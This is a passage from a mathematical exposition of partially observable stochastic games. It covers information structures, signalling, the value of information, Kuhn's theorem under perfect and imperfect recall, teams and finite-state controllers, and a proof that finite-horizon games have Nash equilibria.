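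*Nested* information is more general. The players can be ordered so that each one's private history determines the private histories of everyone lower in the order, but even the best-informed player may not know the state. For example, suppose player 1 sees both players' actions and the result of a private test that identifies the correct table with probability 0.8, while player 2 sees only the columns. Player 1 does best to trust the test at both stages, for an expected payoff of 0.4 per stage and 0.8 in total. If the test were always right, this would be the one-sided game with value 1.

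With *delayed sharing*, players see their own observations at once and everyone else's a fixed number of stages later. A POSG can model this by storing the observations in the state until they are due. In the two-table game, suppose player 1 knows the table from the start and player 2 learns it after the first stage. Player 1 then has no reason to hide the table, since player 2 will learn it anyway, and the value is ½ + 0 = ½.

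A delay also costs a team something, but less than never sharing at all. Take the two Dec-Tiger agents, who must open the same door and avoid the tiger, and let each learn what the other heard one stage late. With two stages this is useless, because they must act in the second stage before the first sounds arrive. With three, they can listen twice, then open a door if their first sounds agreed and listen again if not. The expected payoff is

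$$-4+0.7225\times20-0.0225\times50-0.255\times2=8.815,$$

compared with −6 for listening three times.

Models with sharing usually split each player's knowledge into a common part and a private part. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) includes two extremes, one where players have no common information and know only their own observations and actions, and another where all information is public. Sang and Maheshwari (2026), in *Nash Approximation Gap in Truncated Infinite-horizon Partially Observable Markov Games*, let the information added to the common part at each stage depend on what the players already hold privately, which allows delayed sharing.

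### Public and private observations

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) describes a poker player's own cards as a private observation, and the bets and the cards on the board as public ones. Kovařík and colleagues build this distinction into the model with the *factored-observation stochastic game* (FOSG), in which each player's observation has two labelled parts, a private one and a public one that is the same for everybody.

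Kovařík and colleagues use "public" to mean more than "known to all". A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. It is public if everyone learned it in a way that makes this obvious, as when somebody says it aloud or turns a card face up. In their example, a traveller knows that a friend would happily come to the airport, and the friend knows that the traveller would like a lift. If they have never discussed it, though, the traveller should probably take a taxi.

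Kuhn poker, a tiny version of poker, shows how public information helps in analyzing a game. The deck is a jack, a queen and a king, and each of two players receives one card, so there are six possible deals. If player 1 bets, the public record contains only that bet, and all six deals remain possible. Player 2, holding the queen, can narrow them down to two. But player 1 doesn't know that player 2 holds the queen and must consider what player 2 would do with each card player 2 might hold. Both players know that this reasoning involves only the six deals and the public record so far, so an algorithm can treat that part of the game largely separately from the rest and track beliefs that depend only on public information.

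Erasing the labels from an FOSG gives an ordinary POSG in which each player has the same information, choices and payoffs as before, so the equilibria do not change. But the labels are hard to recover once erased. Kovařík and colleagues examined a betting sequence in limit Texas hold 'em that would be expected to pass through 12 public states. The best existing method for reconstructing these states from the classical game tree found five, and they did not match the rounds of the game.

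In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, so any two players share information about the other players' hands. Kovařík and colleagues represent this shared information by refining the model to include a separate observation for each subset of players.

### Actions as signals

When player 1 plays the paying row with probability $x$, player 2's belief that the table is A moves from ½ to $x$ after Top and to $1-x$ after Bottom. Player 1's action is then a *signal* because it reveals information that only player 1 has. To learn from it, player 2 must see the action, or something that depends on it, and must know how player 1's choice varies with the table. If player 1 tosses a coin in both tables, the action reveals nothing.

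The two possible beliefs after the signal, $x$ and $1-x$, are equally likely and average to ½, the belief before it. Renault (2018), in *Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, explains that signals can spread out player 2's belief but never change its average. Player 1 can also produce any set of beliefs that averages to the initial one by choosing the signal probabilities, and so in effect chooses how far to spread player 2's belief.

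Revealing everything and revealing nothing can both be bad choices. In an example from Renault, a coin selects one of two tables, a or b, for a long repeated game. Only player 1 knows which, and the entries are player 1's payoffs:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table a, Top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table a, Bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table b, Top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table b, Bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

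If player 1 reveals the table, player 2 plays Middle in a and Left in b, and the payoff is 0. If player 1 reveals nothing, player 2 plays Right, which pays 0 on average. Player 1 does better by drawing a row once, choosing Top with probability ¾ in table a and ¼ in table b, and playing that row for the rest of the game. After seeing Top, player 2 assigns probability ¾ to table a, and Left, Middle and Right pay 3, 1 and 1 on average. After Bottom they pay 1, 3 and 1. The row partly reveals the table, which raises the average payoff of Right from 0 to 1, so player 1 gets at least 1 per stage on average, whatever player 2 does.

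In a zero-sum game, the signal carried by player 1's actions works against player 1, who tries to limit it. In a team, the signal is useful, and players may choose actions mainly to inform a partner, as they often do in Hanabi.

### Witsenhausen's intrinsic model

A POSG fixes the order of events in advance. In the 1970s the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen proposed a more general model that starts from who knows what, without fixing the order of events in advance. Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2020) adapted it to games in *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in Intrinsic Form*.

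In the model, each *agent* makes a single decision, so a player who moves at ten stages becomes ten agents. There is a set $\Omega$ of states of nature (unrelated to the observation sets $\Omega_i$), which covers everything left to chance, and a set $U_a$ of decisions for each agent $a$. A *configuration* lists one state of nature and one decision for every agent. Each agent has a partition of the set of configurations and cannot tell apart configurations in the same cell. An agent's strategy is a function from configurations to decisions that is constant on each cell of its partition. When the sets are infinite, a σ-field replaces the partition.

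The two-table game has four agents, one for each player at each stage. With two tables and two possible decisions for each agent, there are 2 × 2⁴ = 32 configurations. If player 2 sees the rows, the partition of player 2's second-stage agent has four cells of eight configurations, one for each pair of first-stage actions. If player 2 sees only the columns, it has two cells of sixteen. Player 1's first-stage agent has two cells of sixteen if it knows the table and a single cell of 32 if it does not. The five variants of the game differ only in the agents' partitions.

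Standard cases from economics also fit. An employer may be unable to see a worker's type, meaning the worker's private information, or unable to see the worker's action. In the first case, configurations that differ only in the worker's type lie in the same cell of the employer's partition. In the second, configurations that differ only in the worker's action lie in the same cell.

No agent's information may depend on that agent's own decision. *Games in Product Form for Demand Response Modelling* (2025) calls this condition "absence of self-information". Even when the partitions satisfy it, a choice of strategies may be consistent with several outcomes or with none. Suppose two agents each choose heads or tails and each sees the other's choice. If both copy the other, both heads and both tails are consistent with their strategies. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no outcome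 is consistent. Witsenhausen therefore also required *solvability*, which means that for every state of nature and every choice of strategies, exactly one set of decisions is consistent.

A model is solvable if it is *causal*, meaning the agents can be ordered so that each one's information depends only on nature and earlier decisions. The order may depend on what happens. Witsenhausen also found a solvable model that is not causal. Every POSG is causal, because a private history contains only past events. In the causal case, the order can be inferred from the partitions in some games. If a follower sees a leader's decision and the leader does not see the follower's, the leader must move first. If two players move simultaneously, neither partition depends on the other's decision, and there is no need to choose an artificial order as in a game tree.

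Witsenhausen's framework also gives an exact condition for when signalling can arise. *Finite Model Approximations and Asymptotic Optimality of Quantized Policies* (2015) defines three classes of information structure for teams whose agents act in sequence. In a *classical* structure, each agent knows everything that earlier agents knew. In a *partially nested* structure, an agent must know what an earlier agent knew only if the earlier agent's decision affects what the later agent sees. All other structures are *nonclassical*. Under partial nesting, a decision can't signal what the agent who made it knew, because any later agent whose observations it affects already knows that. The two-table game is nonclassical if only player 1 knows the table and player 2 sees the rows, because player 1's first row affects what player 2 sees but player 2 doesn't know which table player 1 saw.

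### Can more information hurt?

A single decision maker who knows all the probabilities cannot lose from free information, because they can always ignore it. This argument is incomplete for games, because the other players may know about the information and change their strategies, and the player who receives it cannot reverse that change by ignoring it. According to *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022), the conclusion still holds for zero-sum games but needs a more careful argument.

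In a finite zero-sum game, giving player 1 an extra observation cannot lower the value if player 2's observations stay the same. The value is the most player 1 can guarantee against every strategy of player 2. Player 2 has the same strategies as before, while player 1 keeps all the old ones, with the same payoffs against each strategy of player 2, and gains some new ones. Player 1's best guarantee therefore cannot fall, however player 2 reacts to the change. For the same reason, extra information for player 2 alone cannot raise the value.

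The five variants are consistent with this. If player 2 doesn't know the table but sees the rows, learning the table raises player 1's total from ½ to ¾. If player 2 knows the table, learning it leaves player 1's total at 0. Letting player 2 see the rows lowers player 1's total from 1 to ¾. The theorem does not cover the change from neither player knowing the table to both knowing it, because both players' information improves. This change lowers player 1's total by ½ here, but would raise it in a game where only player 1 could use the knowledge. *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games* (Peski, 2008) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for one structure to be better for a player than another in every zero-sum game. The conditions use *garbling*, which means adding noise to a player's observations.

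When payoffs do not sum to zero, a player can lose by knowing more. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, presents an example by the game theorist Martin Osborne. A fair coin selects one of two states. Player 1 never learns which, and chooses Top or Bottom while player 2 chooses Left, Middle or Right. With one choice of numbers, the payoffs are as follows, player 1's first:

| | Left | Middle | Right |
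|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

If player 2 doesn't know the state, Left is their best choice against either row. Against Top, player 2 gets 0.2 from Left and an average of 0.15 from either Middle or Right. Against Bottom, they get 2 from Left and an average of 1.5 from either Middle or Right. Player 1 expects Left and plays Bottom, and both players get 2.

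Now suppose player 2 learns the state and player 1 knows this. Right is best for player 2 in state 1 and Middle is best in state 2, whatever player 1 does. Player 1 would then get 0 from Bottom and 1 from Top, so plays Top. Player 1's payoff falls from 2 to 1 and player 2's from 2 to 0.3. Player 2 would like to promise to play Left, but player 1 has no reason to believe the promise because player 2 would gain by breaking it. Both players lose only because player 1 knows that player 2 knows the state. If player 2 learned the state in secret, player 1 would still play Bottom and player 2 would get 3.

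Seeing an opponent's move can hurt in the same way. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) describes two firms that sell the same good. Suppose the price is 12 minus the total quantity and production is free. If the firms choose at the same time, each makes 4 units and earns 16. If the second firm sees the first one's choice before making its own, the first firm makes 6 units, the second's best response is 3, and they earn 18 and 9. The second firm earns 7 less because the first can now rely on its reaction. The paper proves that in almost every game some small change in the players' information can have this effect, unless one restricts the changes allowed.

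*Positive value of information in games* (Bassan, Gossner and colleagues, 2003) identifies a class of non-zero-sum games in which more information benefits all the players. In these games, the same outcome is best for everyone. Teams with a common payoff belong to this class: their members can agree to ignore extra information, and nobody has a reason to break the agreement unless doing so helps the whole team.

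Wheeler also argues that free information can leave even a lone decision maker worse off if they know only a lower and an upper bound on a probability. This contradicts the common view that free information can do harm only in games.

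## Strategies, memory and Kuhn's theorem

A player's private history determines what they know at each choice, but not when they randomise. In the two-table game, player 1 can choose a complete plan at random before the first stage or randomise separately at each stage. The two methods are interchangeable if the player remembers everything they have seen and done, but not if the player forgets, in which case even a tiny game can lack an equilibrium.

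### Pure, mixed and behavioural strategies

Let $\mathcal H_i$ be the set of player $i$'s private histories.

- A *pure* strategy is a function $s$ from $\mathcal H_i$ to $A_i$, which picks one action at every private history.
- A *mixed* strategy $\mu$ gives each pure strategy $s$ a probability $\mu(s)$. The player draws one pure strategy before play begins and follows it to the end.
- A *behavioural* strategy $\sigma_i$ gives a lottery $\sigma_i(\cdot\mid h)$ over actions at each private history $h$. The player draws an action on reaching $h$, independently of all earlier draws.

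A behavioural strategy takes far fewer numbers to write down than a mixed strategy. In the two-table game with blank first observations, player 1 has five private histories, one at the start and one for each pair of first-stage actions. That makes $2^5=32$ pure strategies, so a mixed strategy takes 31 numbers (the last probability follows from the others), while a behavioural strategy takes five. With ten stages there are 349,525 private histories, so a behavioural strategy takes 349,525 numbers and a mixed strategy takes $2^{349{,}525}-1$.

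Part of this excess is harmless duplication. A pure strategy that starts with Top also contains instructions for what to do after Bottom, which the player will never need. Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, merge pure strategies that differ only in such instructions. This leaves eight strategies in the two-stage game, each specifying a first row and a second row for each column that player 2 might have picked.

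### Perfect recall

A player has *perfect recall* if, at every decision, they know what they knew and did at all their earlier decisions. In a game tree, this means that any two nodes in the same information set are reached through the same sequence of the player's own information sets and actions. Heymann and colleagues give the corresponding condition for Witsenhausen's model, where a separate agent makes each decision. Each agent, when it acts, must know what the same player's earlier agents knew and did.

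Perfect recall holds automatically in a POSG, because $h_{i,t}$ begins with $h_{i,t-1}$ and $a_{i,t-1}$. It does not require the player to observe the state. Main and Randour (2022) point out in *Different strokes in randomised strategies* that a player can have perfect recall without perfect information. A poker player who never sees the opponent's cards has perfect recall if they remember their own cards and all the bets.

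### Kuhn's theorem and its proof

Two strategies of player $i$ are *equivalent* if each path has the same probability under both, whatever strategies the other players use. Replacing a strategy with an equivalent one therefore doesn't change any player's expected payoff. By Kuhn's theorem (1953), if player $i$ has perfect recall in a finite game, every mixed strategy of player $i$ has an equivalent behavioural strategy, and every behavioural strategy has an equivalent mixed strategy.

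To prove it, start with a mixed strategy $\mu$. A pure strategy is *consistent* with a private history $h$ if it chooses every action of player $i$ that $h$ records. Let $W(h)$ be the total weight that $\mu$ puts on the pure strategies consistent with $h$, and let $W(h,a)$ be the weight of those among them that choose $a$ at $h$. The behavioural strategy is

$$\sigma_i(a\mid h)=\frac{W(h,a)}{W(h)}.$$

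This is the probability that the plan drawn at the start prescribes $a$ at $h$, given that the player has followed it up to $h$. If $W(h)=0$, the lottery at $h$ can be chosen arbitrarily.

Now suppose player $i$ chooses $a$ at $h$ and then observes $o'$, so that the next history is $h'=(h,a,o')$. A pure strategy is consistent with $h'$ exactly when it is consistent with $h$ and chooses $a$ there. Hence $W(h')=W(h,a)$. Take any path on which player $i$ has the histories $h_1,\dots,h_H$ and chooses $a_1,\dots,a_H$. Every pure strategy is consistent with $h_1$, so $W(h_1)=1$, and each numerator cancels the next denominator:

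$$\prod_{t=1}^{H}\sigma_i(a_t\mid h_t)=\frac{W(h_1,a_1)}{W(h_1)}\cdot\frac{W(h_2,a_2)}{W(h_2)}\cdots\frac{W(h_H,a_H)}{W(h_H)}=W(h_H,a_H).$$

The right-hand side is the probability that the plan drawn from $\mu$ contains all of player $i$'s actions on this path, so player $i$'s factor in the path's probability is the same under $\sigma_i$ as under $\mu$. The remaining factors, one from the rules and one from each other player, have not changed. The path's probability is the product of all these factors, so it is also the same under $\sigma_i$ as under $\mu$.

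If $W$ is zero somewhere along the path, let $h_t$ be the first history where this happens. Then $W(h_{t-1},a_{t-1})=0$, so $\sigma_i$ gives $a_{t-1}$ probability zero at $h_{t-1}$. The path therefore has probability zero under both strategies, whatever lottery was chosen at $h_t$. *Nash Equilibria in Partial-Information Games on Markov Chains* (Hespanha and Prandini, 2001) uses the same formula for a two-player POSG with a finite horizon, but does not treat the case where $W$ is zero.

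For the other direction, start with a behavioural strategy $\sigma_i$ and give each pure strategy the weight

$$\mu(s)=\prod_{h\in\mathcal H_i}\sigma_i(s(h)\mid h).$$

In effect, the player makes all the draws in advance, including those for histories that will never arise. The total weight of the pure strategies that choose the player's actions on a given path is the product of $\sigma_i(a_t\mid h_t)$ along that path, because the action probabilities at each other history sum to one.

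### One conversion in numbers

Suppose player 1 in the two-table game uses this mixed strategy:

| Pure strategy | Weight | Stage 1 | After (Top, Left) | After (Top, Right) | After Bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.5 | Top | Top | Top | Top |
| Y | 0.2 | Top | Top | Bottom | Top |
| Z | 0.3 | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom | Bottom |

At the start, X and Y choose Top, so $\sigma_1(\text{Top})=0.7$. After (Top, Left), only X and Y are still possible and both choose Top, so Top has probability 1. After (Top, Right), X and Y again have total weight 0.7, and only Y chooses Bottom, so Bottom has probability 0.2/0.7 = 2/7. After Bottom, only Z is possible, and it chooses Bottom.

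As a check, suppose player 2 plays Right in the first stage. Under the mixed strategy, player 1 plays Top and then Bottom only if the draw was Y, which has probability 0.2. Under the behavioural strategy, the same sequence has probability 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.2. Wrongly including Z, which also prescribes Bottom after (Top, Right), would raise the probability of Bottom there to 0.5 and the result to 0.35.

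Converting back does not recover the original weights. The product formula gives 0.5 to one pure strategy that starts with Top and 0.2 to another, and splits the remaining 0.3 between two strategies that both play Bottom twice. These two differ only in what they prescribe after (Top, Right), a history that neither can reach.

### Infinite games

The proof also works when play goes on forever. A player who tosses a fair coin at every stage then gives each pure strategy probability zero, but $W(h)$ is the probability of a set of pure strategies and is still positive. The division fails when players choose from a continuum of actions, because then $W(h)$ can be zero at every history that the player reaches. Aumann proved the theorem for such games in 1964 by defining a mixed strategy as a rule that depends on a single random number drawn at the start. *Kuhn's Equivalence Theorem for Games in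 Product Form* (2021) extends it to infinite games in Witsenhausen's framework.

The finite proof has also been easy to adapt. *Kuhn's Theorem for Games of the Extensive Form with Unawareness* (2025) follows the textbook argument to prove the same result for games in which players may be unaware of some possible moves.

### A player who forgets

Player 1 chooses L or R twice, forgetting the first choice before making the second. Player 2 guesses L or R without seeing either choice. Player 1 wins 1 from player 2 if the two choices agree and the guess differs from them, and nothing otherwise.

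Suppose player 1 uses a behavioural strategy, with probability $p$ of L at the first choice and $q$ at the second, and player 2 guesses L with probability $r$. Player 1's expected payoff is

$$u=pq(1-r)+(1-p)(1-q)\,r.$$

Player 2's best reply reduces this to the smaller of $pq$ and $(1-p)(1-q)$. Their product is $p(1-p)\,q(1-q)$, which is at most 1/16, so the smaller one is at most 1/4. Player 1 reaches 1/4 with $p=q=\tfrac12$, so $\sup\inf u=\tfrac14$.

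If player 2 commits first, player 1 can choose L twice and get $1-r$, or R twice and get $r$. No other strategy does better, because $u$ is linear in $p$ and in $q$ separately. Player 2 minimises the larger of $r$ and $1-r$ by choosing $r=\tfrac12$, so $\inf\sup u=\tfrac12$. This differs from $\sup\inf u$, so the game has no equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

The game does have a value in mixed strategies, namely ½. Player 1 can earn ½ against any guess by tossing one coin before play to decide between L twice and R twice, and Player 2 can hold the payoff to ½ by guessing at random. The conversion formula would turn Player 1's mixed strategy into a fair coin toss at each choice, and the two choices would then agree only half the time. The proof fails at the step $W(h')=W(h,a)$ because the second choice has a single history, which follows both L and R, so the player cannot tell from it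 which plans to rule out.

The shape of the payoff also explains the failure. When player 2 guesses at random, LL and RR are both best replies, but tossing a separate coin for each move is not. The usual proof of Nash's theorem requires mixtures of best replies to be best replies too, and a behavioural strategy cannot mix LL and RR without sometimes playing LR or RL.

Wichardt (2008), in *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall*, gave an example of a finite game with no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. The game above is close to a variation of it by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Imperfect-Recall Games*, in which a footballer picks a side before the whistle and again just before the kick. On their payoff scale the two values are 0 and 1. They also prove that in a finite zero-sum game, if neither player can gain more than $\varepsilon$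 by deviating, the two values differ by at most $2\varepsilon$. In the game above, they differ by ¼, so for any behavioural strategies, at least one player can gain at least 1/8 by deviating.

A game in which a player forgets can still have an equilibrium. According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), it has one if the same game without forgetting has an equilibrium in which the player uses the same lottery at all the points that forgetting would merge. A forgetful player can use those lotteries too, and has fewer ways to deviate. The guessing game does not meet this condition, because a player who remembers must repeat L after L and R after R. In general, Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether a game with imperfect recall has an equilibrium, even approximately, is complete for a complexity class believed to be harder than NP.

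Another response is to weaken the equilibrium concept. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, treat a player with imperfect recall as several "selves", each of whom takes the others' choices as given, and prove that every finite game has an equilibrium among these selves. In the guessing game, making all three choices by fair coin tosses is one such equilibrium. If player 1's other choice is random, L and R do equally well, and the payoff is ¼. But such equilibria can be far from optimal. Tewolde and colleagues consider two choices that pay 1 if both are left, $\lambda$ if both are right and 0 if they differ. Choosing left twice is an equilibrium among the selves however large $\lambda$ is, because neither self gains by switching alone.

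Researchers disagree about whether a forgetful player should be allowed mixed strategies. A player who tosses a coin before play and acts on it twice has to remember how it landed, so Tewolde and colleagues count mixed strategies as a form of memory and exclude them. *Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) takes the same view. Their objection applies if the player has no memory, but not if the player could write the result on a slip of paper.

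A player may even forget having been at a decision before. Tewolde and colleagues use a version of the "absentminded driver", in which a driver on a road with three identical exits gets 6 for leaving at the third and nothing otherwise. A pure strategy makes the same choice at every exit, so every pure strategy earns 0, as does every lottery over pure strategies. A driver who continues with probability $c$ at each exit earns $6c^2(1-c)$ on average, which is 8/9 at $c=2/3$. This behavioural strategy beats every mixed one, so both directions of Kuhn's theorem can fail. Such forgetting cannot happen in a POSG whose players use their full private histories, since they can count the stages.

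### When the history leaves out a player's own actions

Latha and colleagues let a strategy depend only on the sequence of observations, whereas Bovy and colleagues include the player's own actions in the history. The difference does not matter for pure strategies, because a player can work out their past actions from the strategy and the observations. It can matter when a player randomises at each stage, because the same observations may then be consistent with different past actions.

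If the observations in the guessing game are blank, player 1's observation history at the second choice is (blank, blank) after both L and R. Under the definition with observations only, the POSG is exactly the game without an equilibrium. Hespanha and Prandini call the dependence of strategies on past actions the key to their existence result. Latha and colleagues define the value of a game as a sup inf, which exists whether or not there is an equilibrium, so defining strategies on observations alone does not undermine their definition. However, Kuhn's theorem could not be relied on unless the observations reveal the player's own actions. Storing the latest joint action in the state and showing each player their own part always ensures this.

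Hiding a player's own actions from them also changes how much memory they need. *Partial-Observation Stochastic Games* (Chatterjee and Doyen, 2011) studies games in which player 1 tries to reach a target state with certainty while player 2 tries to prevent it. When both players have partial observation, memory exponential in the size of the game is enough if player 1 sees the results of their own random draws. If an outside device makes the draws and hides the results, the memory needed can grow like a tower of exponentials. Earlier papers had treated the two cases as essentially the same, and Chatterjee and Doyen found errors in their results.

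### Teams as forgetful players

Suppose two teammates replace player 1 in the guessing game. Each chooses L or R, they cannot communicate, and the payoffs are unchanged. If they toss separate coins, they can guarantee only ¼, but if they agree on one coin toss before play, they can guarantee ½. Any team with a common payoff can be described as a single player who forgets what one member knew when another member acts. Carminati and colleagues formalise this equivalence, in which mixed strategies describe teams that coordinate before play and behavioural strategies describe teams whose members randomise independently.

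The Dec-Tiger agents did not have this problem because they had no opponent, and a team without an opponent can always do its best with a pure profile. An opponent makes randomness useful, and the team then has to randomise together. If all three people in the guessing game are separate players, Nash's theorem does apply, and it is an equilibrium for each of them to toss a fair coin. The team then gets only ¼, although it could secure ½ by agreeing on a plan.

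Forgetting can come from hidden actions or from private information. *A Marriage between Adversarial Team Games and 2-player Games* (2022) shows that hidden actions are easier to deal with. If the team has drawn a joint plan and a member's action does not depend on private information, the others can infer the action from the plan, so treating it as visible does not change what the team can achieve. They cannot infer private information, such as a card, from the plan, and treating it as visible would let a teammate act on a card they have not seen.

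Carminati and colleagues convert a game between teams into one with perfect recall, in which each team becomes a single player who tracks what its members might know. The new game can be exponentially larger than the original, depending on how much the teammates' information differs. Some such increase is unavoidable unless P = NP. Algorithms can find optimal strategies for a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in time polynomial in the size of the tree, but with imperfect recall the problem is NP-hard even for coordinated teams. Carminati and colleagues place the problem for uncoordinated teams in a class believed to be harder still.

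When teams cannot coordinate their randomness, sup inf and inf sup may differ, as in the guessing game. *Common Information Belief based Dynamic Programs for Stochastic Zero-sum Games* (Kartik, Nayyar and Mitra, 2021) therefore computes a separate bound for each in games between teams. If the game has a value, both bounds equal it.

### Finite-state controllers

Private histories grow with every stage, so practical strategies often use a fixed amount of memory. A *finite-state controller* has a finite set $M$ of memory states. At each stage it picks an action based on its current memory state and the latest observation, then moves to a new memory state. A *memoryless* strategy is a controller with one memory state. Tewolde and colleagues note that the first programs to beat top humans at no-limit Texas hold 'em were designed to forget parts of the past so they could represent the present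 in more detail.

In the guessing game with blank observations, a memoryless player 1 must use the same probability $p$ of L at both choices. Player 2 can then hold the payoff to the smaller of $p^2$ and $(1-p)^2$, which is at most ¼. If player 2 commits first, player 1 can still get at least ½ by choosing the same side both times. The game therefore has no equilibrium when player 1 is limited to memoryless strategies, although it has one with full private histories. Three memory states are enough to restore the equilibrium. Player 1's controller tosses a coin in the first state to make the first choice, then moves to one of two states that record the result and repeats that choice.

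A lottery over controllers also restores it, without any extra memory inside the controllers. Player 1 draws "always L" or "always R" with equal probability before play and gets ½. This works in general. For a given number $k$ of memory states, there are only finitely many controllers that involve no chance, namely

$$k\cdot|A_i|^{\,k|\Omega_i|}\cdot k^{\,k|\Omega_i|},$$

where the factors count the starting states, the action rules and the memory rules. In the guessing game that is 2 controllers for $k=1$ and 32 for $k=2$. If each player picks one controller from such a list, the result is a one-shot game with finitely many choices, so it has an equilibrium in lotteries by Nash's theorem. This holds even if play never ends, provided that the players discount future rewards.

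An equilibrium among a fixed list of controllers rules out gains only from switching to other controllers on that list. For example, suppose two players play matching pennies twice and each must show the same side both times. Choosing the side by a coin toss is then an equilibrium, but a player who could react to the first stage would win the second for certain.

Main and Randour show that lotteries over finite-memory controllers cannot replace randomness inside them when play goes on forever. A memoryless player who tosses a coin at every stage can produce infinitely many sequences of actions. Without informative observations, a deterministic controller with $k$ memory states must start repeating itself within $k$ stages, so a lottery over finitely many such controllers can produce only finitely many sequences. With finite memory, mixed strategies are therefore strictly weaker than behavioural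 ones, the reverse of what happens in the guessing game. Randomness in the memory updates adds further power. A controller that randomises its updates and either its starting state or its actions can reproduce any strategy that a finite-state controller can generate.

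## Existence of a Nash equilibrium in finite-horizon games

A finite game always has a Nash equilibrium if the players remember everything they have observed and done. If a player remembers too little, an equilibrium may not exist, even in a game as small as the guessing game.

### The theorem

Take a POSG with finitely many players, states, actions and observations and a finite horizon $H$. Suppose that all players know the model, that each player's strategy may depend on their whole private history, including their own past actions, and that each player judges strategies by the expected total reward $u_i$. Then the game has a Nash equilibrium in behavioural strategies.

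The theorem holds for any reward functions, so it covers fully cooperative games, fully competitive games and those in between. It does not guarantee that a pure equilibrium exists or that the equilibrium is unique.

### The proof

The idea is to replace the POSG with a one-shot game in which each player picks a complete plan, use Nash's theorem to show that this game has an equilibrium, and translate that equilibrium back to the POSG.

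At stage $t$, player $i$ has at most $|\Omega_i|^{t}\,|A_i|^{t-1}$ private histories. The total over all $H$ stages, $|\mathcal H_i|$, is therefore finite, so player $i$ has finitely many pure strategies, at most $|A_i|^{|\mathcal H_i|}$.

Next, fill in a payoff table with one cell for each profile $s=(s_1,\dots,s_n)$ of pure strategies. The cell contains the numbers

$$u_i(s)=\sum_\tau \Pr(\tau\mid s)\sum_{t=1}^H R_i(s_t,a_t),$$

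one for each player, where the outer sum runs over the finitely many paths $\tau$. If the players use mixed strategies $\mu=(\mu_1,\dots,\mu_n)$, player $i$'s payoff $u_i(\mu)$ is the average of the cells, weighted by the probability of each profile.

Now apply Nash's argument, here in his version of 1951. For a mixed profile $\mu$, let

$$g_{i,s}(\mu)=\max\{0,\;u_i(s,\mu_{-i})-u_i(\mu)\}$$

be what player $i$ would gain by switching to the pure strategy $s$. Define a new profile that shifts weight towards the strategies with gains:

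$$\mu_i'(s)=\frac{\mu_i(s)+g_{i,s}(\mu)}{1+\sum_{r}g_{i,r}(\mu)}.$$

In matching pennies, for example, if both players show heads for certain, player 2 loses 1 but would win 1 by switching to tails, a gain of 2. The formula lowers player 2's probability of heads from 1 to 1/3 and leaves player 1's strategy unchanged.

The map from $\mu$ to $\mu'$ is continuous and sends the set of mixed profiles, which is closed, bounded and convex, into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, it has at least one fixed point $\mu^*$. No player can gain by deviating from $\mu^*$. Since $u_i(\mu^*)$ is an average over the pure strategies that player $i$ uses, at least one of them, say $s$, does no better than the average. Its gain is 0, so the map divides its weight by $1+\sum_r g_{i,r}(\mu^*)$. The weight is positive and does not change, so the gains, which are nonnegative, must all be 0. Therefore no pure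 strategy beats $\mu_i^*$, and no mixture does either.

By Kuhn's theorem, each player $i$ has a behavioural strategy $\sigma_i^*$ equivalent to $\mu_i^*$. The profiles $\mu^*$ and $\sigma^*$ give every path the same probability, so they give every player the same payoff.

It remains to check that nobody gains by deviating to some other behavioural strategy $\sigma_i'$, since Nash's argument considered only mixed ones. By the other direction of Kuhn's theorem, $\sigma_i'$ has an equivalent mixed strategy $\mu_i'$. Hence

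$$u_i(\sigma_i',\sigma_{-i}^*)=u_i(\mu_i',\mu_{-i}^*)\le u_i(\mu_i^*,\mu_{-i}^*)=u_i(\sigma_i^*,\sigma_{-i}^*),$$

which completes the proof.

In a two-player zero-sum game, von Neumann's minimax theorem can replace Nash's theorem, and the equilibrium is then a saddle point. Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues (2026), in *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs*, give this version of the argument for games in which an adversary chooses what an agent observes. The payoff at a saddle point is the value of the game, so every finite-horizon zero-sum POSG has a value. *An ε-Optimal Sequential Approach for Solving zs-POSGs* (2026) starts from this fact and presents a method for finding strategies that come within a chosen margin of the value.

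### Hespanha and Prandini's version

Hespanha and Prandini published this proof for two players in 2001. In their model, each player minimises their own cost, and the two costs need not be opposed. They convert mixed strategies to behavioural ones with a function, and show that it reaches every behavioural strategy. If a behavioural deviation lowered a player's cost, a corresponding mixed strategy would also lower it in the table game, which contradicts the choice of $\mu^*$.

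They also state that an equilibrium in deterministic strategies may not exist, so they let the players randomise. They give no example, but matching pennies, which is a POSG with a single stage, is one. *Nash Equilibria for Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2012) has the same problem when it builds an equilibrium backwards from one-stage games. Some of these games have no pure equilibrium, so the construction needs lotteries at each stage.

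Hespanha and Prandini's second result describes an equilibrium without the table. It uses a function $V_i$ for each player that assigns an expected future cost to each private history. A strategy profile is an equilibrium exactly when there are functions $V_i$ such that, at every private history that can arise, the player's lottery minimises the expected sum of the current cost and $V_i$ at the next history, and the minimum equals $V_i$ at the present one. This resembles the recursion for an MDP, but each player has to average over the hidden state and the opponent's private history, with probabilities that depend on the opponent's strategy, so the two players' recursions must be solved together. The existence theorem guarantees that suitable functions exist, but the paper gives no efficient way to find them.

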